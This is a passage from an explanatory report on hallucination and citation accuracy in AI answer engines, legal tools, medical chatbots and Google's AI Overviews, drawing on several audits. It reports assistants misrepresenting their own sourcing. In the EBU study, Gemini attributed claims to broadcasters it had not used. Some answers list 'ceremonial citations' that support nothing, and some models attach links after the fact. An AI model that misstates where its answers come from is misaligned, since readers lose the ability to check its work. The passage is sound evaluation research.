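If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has a 5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 14 has a 13% chance. So Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 13.6% could mean that only about one claim in a hundred was unsupported. This also helps to explain why Vectara found higher rates for longer articles, which allow longer summaries.

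Models that write little have an advantage for the same reason, and so do models that stay close to the article's wording. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, point out that a model could avoid hallucinations entirely by copying parts of the article. But such a summary often wouldn't be useful.

### Good with documents, poor from memory

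FACTS Grounding, Google's test of answers based on a supplied document, closes part of this loophole by also failing answers that avoid the question. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the reply that it "faced challenges" fails even though the financial report supports it. The test also covers more kinds of work than Vectara's, including answering questions and rewriting documents. The table compares models' FACTS Grounding results, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, with the same models' accuracy on the closed-book questions of FACTS Parametric.

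| Model | Grounding: passed with the document | Parametric: right from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Small models store fewer facts, but when given a document, they only have to find the fact and restate it. That is how GPT-5 mini could pass more than half of the Grounding test while getting 16% of the Parametric questions right. Its Parametric score also understates its reliability, because it abstained on 67.6% of those questions instead of guessing.

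o3 had the reverse problem. It knew slightly more than GPT-5 but passed about half as often when it had a document. Since one unsupported claim fails an answer even if the claim is true, a model that adds background from memory can lose marks for what it knows. Broad knowledge doesn't have to cause this, though. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the best memory score and was still only about five points behind the leader on Grounding. A company choosing a model to answer questions from its own documents would therefore learn little from a closed-book ranking.

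### What the automated judges miss

Both boards rely on automated judges, which make enough mistakes to affect the scores. FACTS averages the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own answers. Cheng and colleagues compared each judge with human raters on 320 responses. The rates they report imply that the raters accepted 252 responses and rejected 68. GPT-5 rejected 115, including 69 that the raters had accepted. Gemini rejected only 75, but it accepted 35 of the 68 that the raters had rejected.

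On average, the two judges accepted 70% of the responses, while the raters accepted 79%. If the judges are equally strict with the answers on the leaderboard, its scores are several points too low.

Tamber and colleagues examined the judges used for summaries, including Vectara's. Most of the team worked at Vectara, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of its detector. Their hardest test was FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten summaries each, all from different models. Its creators picked articles on which existing detectors had disagreed. Human annotators then labelled each problem in a summary as one of three kinds:

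- "unwanted" if the article contradicts the statement or doesn't support it
- "benign" if the statement is missing from the article but general knowledge supports it
- "questionable" if the case is unclear

Tamber and colleagues scored the detectors on summaries that were either clean or had unwanted problems. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. An open version of HHEM scored 52.6% when it judged whole summaries. The best existing method, OpenAI's o3-mini with a suitable prompt, scored 68.8%. These figures are lower than they would be on typical text, especially for HHEM, because its disagreements with other detectors helped determine which articles were in the test. On three other sets of summaries, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 85% with its best prompt. Vectara's new board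 uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may be more accurate than the open one.

Tamber and colleagues then built a judge called FaithJudge. To help it assess a summary, they give it other models' summaries of the same article, with the annotators' comments on them. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted problems and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. It can rank models on articles that people have already annotated, but it can't check a new answer in a product, where no such comments exist.

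A better judge can also change how models rank. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, Vectara's earlier leaderboard ordered 16 differently from the human annotators, while FaithJudge ordered six differently. But the annotators' ranking also depended on which kinds of problem counted. Benign additions are hard to judge because a strict reader of the instructions would fail them, but most users wouldn't mind them. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries with benign additions.

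In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested leading detectors on data that included longer source texts. They report that the detectors still have ample room to improve, and that simply asking a language model to judge an answer works about as well as more elaborate methods.

### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Legal publishers made some of the strongest promises about retrieval. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* quotes Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters on avoiding them, and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" legal citations. None of these companies published evidence. The final version of the study, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of the products:

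- Lexis+ AI, which draws on LexisNexis's collection of cases, statutes and commentary
- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, which searches a similar collection and appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4
- Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, which searches only a library of guidance written by the company's lawyers

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same 202 questions without search. They registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products look bad.

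| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Has a state court decided a prisoner's federal claim if its ruling doesn't mention federal law? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one federal court region accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says a pedestrian can be charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels? |
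| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser v. Cynosure*? |

Magesh and colleagues graded answers on whether they were true and whether the cited sources supported them. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "No" is a hallucination. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* is also a hallucination, because that case is about police questioning and doesn't support the answer. A correct answer with no source counts as incomplete, and so does a refusal.

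Their standard for support requires more than agreement with the retrieved text. An answer that accurately repeats a ruling still counts as a hallucination if the ruling doesn't apply in the relevant state.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% |

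GPT-4's hallucination rate was 43%, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review in LLRX, an online journal on law and technology. Lexis+ AI's rate was well under half that. Westlaw's was ten points lower than GPT-4's, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 25 with this many questions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the companies haven't disclosed everything else their systems do.

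Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI largely because it gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth, while Ask Practical Law AI and the other Thomson Reuters tool each did so in more than two fifths. Refusing is better than inventing a rule, but a lawyer who gets a complete answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

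### Why the legal tools went wrong

Retrieval causes some of the errors in legal answers. Search systems mostly match text, but whether a ruling applies also depends on where and when a court issued it, and on conditions that the matching paragraph may not mention. Sometimes no single document answers the question, because the law has developed over many decisions.

Lexis+ AI made this kind of error in an answer about abortion law when it applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes the older standard and that no court has overturned. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a valid case that seemed to confirm the answer.

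A tool can also introduce errors when it writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Its answer didn't correct the false premise and offered *Luther v. Locke*, apparently because the names were similar. The case is real, but the opinion isn't notable, since only one later decision outside the case itself has cited it. Lexis+ AI's description also implied that a Judge Ellis wrote the opinion, when the author was a Judge Brinkema.

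Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to support a claim about deadlines that was probably false. Magesh and colleagues consider subtler errors, such as the one about *Casey*, a larger risk. A lawyer can catch these only by reading the cited case and checking whether it is still good law.

### Were the tests fair to the vendors?

The disagreement is partly about the word "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases and laws, while another applied it to any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, and its tool did link to real documents. By that standard, the answer about Judge Wilgarten contains no hallucination. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for everything would also meet that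 standard. They are right that such a promise is of little use to a lawyer, although it does rule out the invented cases that courts have punished lawyers for citing.

Ask Practical Law AI can't search most case law, but questions about case law still seem fair. Thomson Reuters marketed the library behind the tool for general legal research in all major practice areas, so customers could reasonably expect answers.

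A stronger objection is that the results are old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. The tools date from late 2023 and early 2024, and models have improved much since then. LLRX's review also describes an earlier Stanford study in which hallucination rates on legal questions fell from 88% for Llama 2 and 69% for GPT-3.5 to 58% for GPT-4. GPT-4's rate was 15 points lower in the later study, so the choice of questions can affect the rate as much as a new model does.

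The rates of 17% and 33% are therefore poor estimates for the products lawyers use now. The same kinds of error probably persist, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking still failed on about a third of their legal claims in HalluHard with search turned on.

*AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), notes that the legal tools sometimes produced sound, detailed research. That makes them a useful starting point if the lawyer has time to check the result.

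### Checking an answer after writing it

Software can do some of this checking before the user sees the answer. Researchers at Google and other institutions built an early example, RARR, in 2022. They designed it to write questions about a draft, search the web for answers, edit the parts that the evidence contradicted, and leave the rest unchanged.

A typical check has four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims and makes each one understandable without its neighbours. "It is 42 metres tall" becomes "The lighthouse on Tarsk is 42 metres tall."
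2. The system looks for evidence on each claim, either in the pages it has already retrieved or through a new search.
3. A model or a smaller detector decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. The system keeps the supported claims and corrects or deletes the others. It should then check the revised text, because rewriting can add new errors.

The evidence used in the second step determines which errors the system can fix. In the invented lighthouse example, the model took the opening date from a museum page and the wrong height from a travel blog, and supplied the rest itself. The table shows what would happen to each claim if the system checked it against those two pages, or if it instead ran a new search and found an accurate history of the island.

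| Claim in the draft | Checked against the same pages | Checked with a new search |
|---|---|---|
| First lit in 1871 (true) | Kept | Kept |
| 42 metres tall (false) | Kept | Corrected to 24 metres |
| Built of granite (true) | Deleted | Kept |
| Last keeper left in 1979 (false) | Deleted | Corrected to 1988 |

Checking the answer against the same pages makes it fully grounded, but keeps the blog's mistake and removes a true statement. The new search does better here only because it finds a good page, and the model must also follow that page rather than the blog.

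Google's comparison of judge models with human raters gives an idea of how much checking responses against their sources can help. The raters rejected 21% of the 320 responses. If a product had withheld every response that GPT-5 rejected, 205 would have been left, of which the raters had rejected 11%. The check would have about halved the share of bad responses, but it would also have withheld more than a quarter of the good ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the share would have fallen to 14%, with a sixth of the good responses withheld. A system that corrects individual claims could keep much of the withheld material, but it would still sometimes change sentences that were right.

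Splitting an answer into claims doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. On FaithBench, it raised the open HHEM detector's balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 66.7%. But across the four sets of summaries that Tamber and colleagues used, GPT-4o averaged 73% when it judged claim by claim and about 77% when it judged whole summaries. The prompts differed, so splitting may not be the only reason for the gap. One likely problem is that splitting can hide errors in how claims fit together. Suppose an article says a director resigned in May and the company lost money that month. If the summary says she resigned because of the losses, a checker given the resignation and the losses as separate claims will pass both and miss the invented cause.

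Checking also takes time and money. An answer with 30 claims needs about 30 comparisons, and many more steps if each claim requires its own search. HalluHard's judge searched up to five times per claim. A small detector makes the comparisons much cheaper, but it can be less accurate. The open HHEM detector has only 110 million weights, and its average accuracy was about ten points below GPT-4o's best result.

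LexisNexis says that every prompt to Lexis+ AI passes through at least five "checkpoints", but the tool hallucinated on 17% of the questions. Its abortion answer followed the cited case's description of the law, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. To catch the error, the system would have had to search for later rulings and find that the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey*.

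## Whether the citations support the sentences they follow

Generative search engines put links beside their sentences so that readers can check an answer without trusting the model. This works only if each linked page supports the sentence it is cited for. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how often it does.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their own links fully support:

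recall = fully supported statements / all statements about the world

Citation precision is the share of links that support the statement they follow:

precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of links in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number of links that support part of a statement, counted only when the statement's links together support all of it and no single link does so alone.

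Suppose a search engine answers a question about the invented lighthouse on Tarsk with four sentences and five links:

| Sentence | What the linked pages contain | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was first lit in 1871. | The museum page gives this date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 42 metres tall. | The travel blog gives this height, and the museum page gives none | Yes | 1 of 2 |
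| It opens on Saturdays, and entry is free. | The tourist office's page gives the day, and the ferry company's page mentions free entry | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| Its last keeper left in 1979. | No link | No | None |

Three of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 75%. Two links each fully support their sentence and two more support one together, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. The second sentence and its link to the blog count as successes even though the lighthouse is actually 24 metres tall, because recall and precision measure whether sources support the sentences, not whether the sentences are true.

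An engine could do well on one measure by neglecting the other. If it put links after only the first sentence, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. If it put all four pages after every sentence, recall would stay at 75%, but only 4 of the 16 links would help, and precision would fall to 25%.

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement. They expect support for every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious. Some of the missing citations that lower recall are therefore harmless.

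### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used these measures in the first large audit of generative search engines. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four products. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit, how-to topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. A team of 34 paid raters read the answers and the linked pages. Three people rated each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of raters agreed at least 82% of the time.

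| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average across the four engines, links fully supported only about half of the sentences, and a quarter of the links did not support the sentences they followed. YouChat often gave no links, which greatly lowers the first average. For the other three engines, an average of 65% of sentences were fully supported.

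Some of the bad links led to pages that were closely related to the claim but didn't support it. One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The link led to a NASA page about the first exoplanet whose existence Webb had confirmed. A reader who glanced at the page would see the right telescope and the words "first exoplanet", and might not notice that it described a different achievement.

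Recall was highest, at 63.4%, for Google queries that have a short answer on Wikipedia. It was 44.3% for the All Souls questions, such as whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Few pages answer such a question directly. Liu and colleagues suspect that when the search finds no direct answer, the engines write sentences that their citations don't support.

The engines with the most precise links got the lowest ratings for usefulness. The correlation between the two was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Liu and colleagues think this is because some engines copy more closely from their sources. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to its sources' wording. Copying makes a link likely to support its sentence, but the copied text can fail to answer the question. Asked about the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied accurate statements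 about biological evolution.

However, the correlation is based on only four engines. Even if the two measures were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in 25 with so few engines. The usefulness ratings also differed by less than 0.3 points. A safer conclusion is that raters found the answers useful whether or not the links were good. They rated usefulness before checking the links, much as an ordinary user would, so a company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to improve its citations.

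### Medical answers

Bad citations matter more in medicine, where a reader may act on a single detail. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an automated test called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on Mayo Clinic articles for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. Five systems then answered each question and listed their sources. Only GPT-4 with Bing could search the web.

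GPT-4 also served as the judge. It split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the list. A statement passed if any of them supported it, wherever the link appeared. This is more lenient than citation recall, which counts only a sentence's own links. The judge's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs, which was higher than the doctors' average rate of agreement with one another.

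Even under the lenient rule, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with search were not supported by its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Search did fix the problem of dead links. The four systems without it gave a working link only 40–70% of the time.

The unsupported statements probably clustered in certain answers. In a sample of 72 answers that a doctor checked, the answers averaged between four and five statements. If GPT-4's answers with search were about that long, and 30% of statements lacked support at random, only about a fifth of the answers would have been fully supported, but more than half were. A reader who finds one link that doesn't support its statement therefore has reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

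A source can support a claim and still be the wrong one to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a page on adult doses may fully support a sentence about a drug but be dangerous if a parent relies on it for a child. SourceCheckup tests only whether the source exists and supports the claim.

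### Deep research agents

Deep research products read more pages and write longer reports, so they have more chances both to find good support and to get a link wrong. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these products and ordinary answer engines in August 2025 on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debated issues, often in loaded wording ("Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"). Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed the other 135.

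DeepTRACE builds two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement. The second marks which sources support it, according to an automated judge. Comparing the two separates groundedness from correct citation. If a row of the second grid is empty, no listed source supports the statement. If the row has a mark where the first grid has none, that source supports the statement but the answer doesn't cite it there.

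The table gives the share of relevant statements that at least one listed source supports, and the share of links that lead to a supporting source. The second measure is similar to citation precision, except that partial support does not count.

| Product | Statements with support | Links that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 87.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat, deep research | 25.4% | 72.3% |
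| Copilot, Think Deeper | 9.8% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 2.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini, deep research | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 41.1% | 31.4% |

The lowest figures for supported statements are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged 30 statements and about six links, with 58% of the links good, so each report had three or four good links. But the judge considered only about seven of the 30 statements relevant to the question. If just 2.5% of those were supported, there would be about one supported statement in every six reports, and nearly all the good links would have to be attached to introductions and other passages that the judge had set aside as irrelevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem. GPT-5's deep research mode has exactly 87.5% for supported statements and for three other measures, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

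The figures for links are more plausible, although the judge is imprecise. Its verdicts on 100 pairs had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts. If the judge and the people each accepted about half of the pairs, they agreed on roughly 81%. An error rate of that size can't explain the gap between GPT-5's two modes, one of which gave accurate links 31% of the time and the other 79%. A product's brand is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its links.

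GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements and nearly 200 links. If 79% of links support the statements they follow, about 40 links in an average report would not, and a reader would have to check every link to find them. Good links don't guarantee a balanced answer either, since 55% of GPT-5's deep research answers to debate questions gave only one side.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 40–68% of links were accurate for the ordinary engines from You.com, Microsoft and Perplexity. In 2023, Liu's raters had found 64–90% accurate for products from the same companies. The later results make it unlikely that the problem had largely gone away by 2025. The drop doesn't prove that the products got worse, because the later study used more contentious questions and gave no partial credit.

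### Tracing a news excerpt to its source

Journalists have a particular interest in citations because a wrong one can deprive a publisher of readers or attribute to it something it never reported. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries.

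More than 60% of the answers were wrong, according to Futurism. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. TechStory reports that 154 of Grok 3's 200 links were broken, and that more than half of Gemini's were broken or invented. The tools seldom declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

People rarely ask a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt. An ordinary search engine can match an exact phrase, whereas a chatbot may turn the excerpt into a different query and lose the wording that would have identified the article. The researchers also used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find, but the test doesn't fairly compare Google with the chatbots, because it excluded any excerpt on which Google had failed.

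Some of the publishers blocked the companies' software, which may have prevented the tools from accessing the original articles. That could explain why a tool failed to find an article, but not why it invented a link to it. Blocking also did not always prevent identification. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which had blocked its software.

Some other faults matter more to publishers than to readers. The tools often linked to a copy of an article on a site such as Yahoo News, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. The publisher loses a visit, but a reader can check the words just as well on the copy. The 60% error rate therefore doesn't measure how often links fail in everyday answers. The invented links are more worrying because neither readers nor publishers can use them.

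### Journalists grade the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, came closer to ordinary use. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and during that time lifted any blocks on the assistants' access to their sites.

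271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or was comparably serious in another of these areas. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no links.

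| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The EBU's own headline figure for accuracy is 20%, because it also counts misquotations.

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest answers with significant factual errors. A correct answer can still leave the reader no way to confirm it, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. However, about a fifth of Gemini's answers with direct quotations significantly misrepresented them, compared with 4–11% for the other assistants.

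The wording of the prompts may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as attributing a statement to the broadcaster while linking to another site or to nothing. No other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suggests that Gemini was complying with the request in words only. Gemini might have scored much better without the request. The other three assistants had significant sourcing problems in 18% of their answers, which is probably a better guide to how common such problems were than the overall 31%.

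Some answers list sources they don't use. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting anything. DeepTRACE found that YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per report and never cited two thirds of them.

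Perplexity also took a lack of coverage as evidence that an event had not happened. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing on GPB's site and answered that, according to GPB, he had not. A reader who followed the link would find no sentence to compare with the claim.

### Whether the results still apply

All these products have changed since the audits. The EBU tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of the Tow Center's tools were older still. In the BBC's part of the EBU study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier round that the BBC published in February 2025. Some of that fall may come from easier questions. The organisers had to choose questions further in advance for the later round, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, on which assistants tend to do worse.

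More recent tests suggest that models newer than those in these audits still link to real pages that don't support their claims. In HalluHard, nearly half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims about research papers had this fault, even with search. The news test by Suzgun and colleagues in February 2026 used newer chatbots than the EBU did, but it graded their answers rather than checking whether each link supported its sentence, so we can't tell from it how much the EBU's 31% would have changed.

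The lack of a human comparison is harder to fix. None of these audits asked people to answer the same questions with links and graded their answers by the same rules. Human writers also cite sources that don't support their claims, even in clinical guidelines, and some of the invalid references in GHOSTCITE had spread from one published paper to the next. A fair comparison would give journalists the EBU's questions and a time limit, mix their answers with the chatbots', and have colleagues grade them all blind. Until someone does this, the audits can't establish that chatbots cite worse than people do. Readers can still use them to judge how far to trust a chatbot's link, because that doesn't depend on how often people make the same mistakes.

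The news organisations also have a stake in the outcome. The EBU used its findings to call for stricter oversight of AI companies and more control over how they use its members' work, and one participant, Canada's CBC, is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names keeps graders from favouring one company, but they could still be strict with all four. Liu's raters and SourceCheckup's doctors had no such stake, and those studies also found many unsupported statements.

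### Links that come after the answer

A model can cite a page that supports its sentence without having taken the statement from that page. It may have answered from parametric memory and then looked for a page that seemed to support the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also influenced what the model wrote.

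Their example is a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It is asked for the capital and has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. If it cites the first, nobody can tell from the answer whether it used the document or merely found the word "Berlin" there. If it cites the second, the citation is plainly wrong, probably because the model was matching words.

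To look for this behaviour, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. They used real Google questions and passages from Wikipedia:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
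3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The bare phrase contains no information about the question. A model that cites pages for their content should ignore it, so a citation to the altered document suggests word matching. The model produced the same phrase again in 63–70% of cases, and the results cover only those cases:

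| Where the researchers added the phrase | Model cited the document for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common and describe up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. That overstates the result, because the 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation. The share of ordinary citations that the model adds after the fact could be higher or lower. The low figure for random documents suggests that a matching phrase is rarely enough to get a document cited unless the rest of the document fits the subject. On a page about penguins, the model might treat a stray "Emperor penguin" as part of the evidence.

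Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model and that adding text to a document may itself change which passages the model relies on. Confirming the explanation would require examining the model's internal workings as it writes. A complementary test would be to alter the fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. ClashEval ran a similar test, though without looking at citations, and found that models often replaced a correct answer from memory with the altered one on the page.

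If a page is reliable and supports the sentence, a reader checking that one fact has little reason to care whether the model found the page before or after writing the answer. The order matters more when people use the links to judge how the model reached its answer. A model that starts with an answer and then picks a page that agrees with it may pass over pages that disagree. The reader sees one supporting link and can't tell whether it is typical of the evidence or the only page that agrees. In law or medicine, where several documents may bear on a question, this could make a guess look like a conclusion from research.

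Whether a model used the page it cites also matters to the people who maintain the documents. If a hospital corrects a dose in its guidelines, it needs the chatbot's answer to change too. A model that had been answering from memory may keep giving the old dose, and may still cite the corrected page if enough of the words match.

### Making links more reliable

The simplest way to produce citations is to write the answer first, then search for a page to attach to each sentence. This can give every sentence a plausible link, but Wallat and colleagues point out that such links can't reflect how the model reached its answer, because they were added afterward. Most systems of the kind tested here ask the model to cite as it writes, so the citations can reflect how it reached the answer, but this isn't guaranteed. A stricter design has the model choose the supporting passages first, then write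 only from those.

Developers can also restrict the model's output, as GopherCite's developers did with quotations. This prevents invented quotations, but it can't ensure that a real quotation supports the answer. The same approach could prevent invented web addresses, since the software already has a list of the pages it retrieved.

Another option is to check each link after the model has written the answer and remove the bad ones. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the bad links and wrongly removes 10% of the good ones. It would raise average precision from 74.5% to about 93% for the engines that Liu and colleagues tested. But if each supported sentence depended on a single link, losing those good links would lower recall from 51.5% to about 46%.

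To raise recall, the system has to either search again for each unsupported sentence or delete it. A second search takes time and brings back the problem of finding links after the answer is written. Deletion takes less time and would bring recall close to 100%, but it would have removed nearly half of the sentences that the engines of 2023 wrote, including many true ones.

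## Google's AI Overviews: why the audits disagree

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google puts above the ordinary results of many searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives them 2.5 billion monthly users, which probably makes them the most widely seen product that answers questions from the web. Three teams audited them in 2026 and got very different results. The linked pages failed to support 11% of the claims in one audit and 53% of the statements in another, or 43% after correcting for the judge's mistakes. Much of that gap comes from what the teams asked and how they counted.

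### What Google promises

A customised Gemini model writes the overviews, working with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews appear only when its systems expect a summary to be especially helpful and have high confidence in its quality. Google also claims to hold sources on health and money to a higher standard.

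Google made its main claim in *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 blog post about some widely mocked answers. It wrote that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language model products might, because they show only information that top web results back up. It attributed most errors to misread queries, misread pages and a lack of good information. When someone asked how many rocks to eat, for example, the overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The answer was false, even though it was grounded in the article the overview linked to.

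Google's claim is about groundedness, which outsiders can test by comparing overviews with the pages they cite. The post also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts Google displays above some results, but gave no accuracy figure for either. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to click the links.

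### Short factual questions

The New York Times commissioned an audit from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi asked Google the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's detector, HallOumi++, checked each sentence against the cited sources. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

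One of the wrong overviews gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the audit from Oumi's side. The comparison of links between the two models rests on only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could assess an overview from each:

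| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

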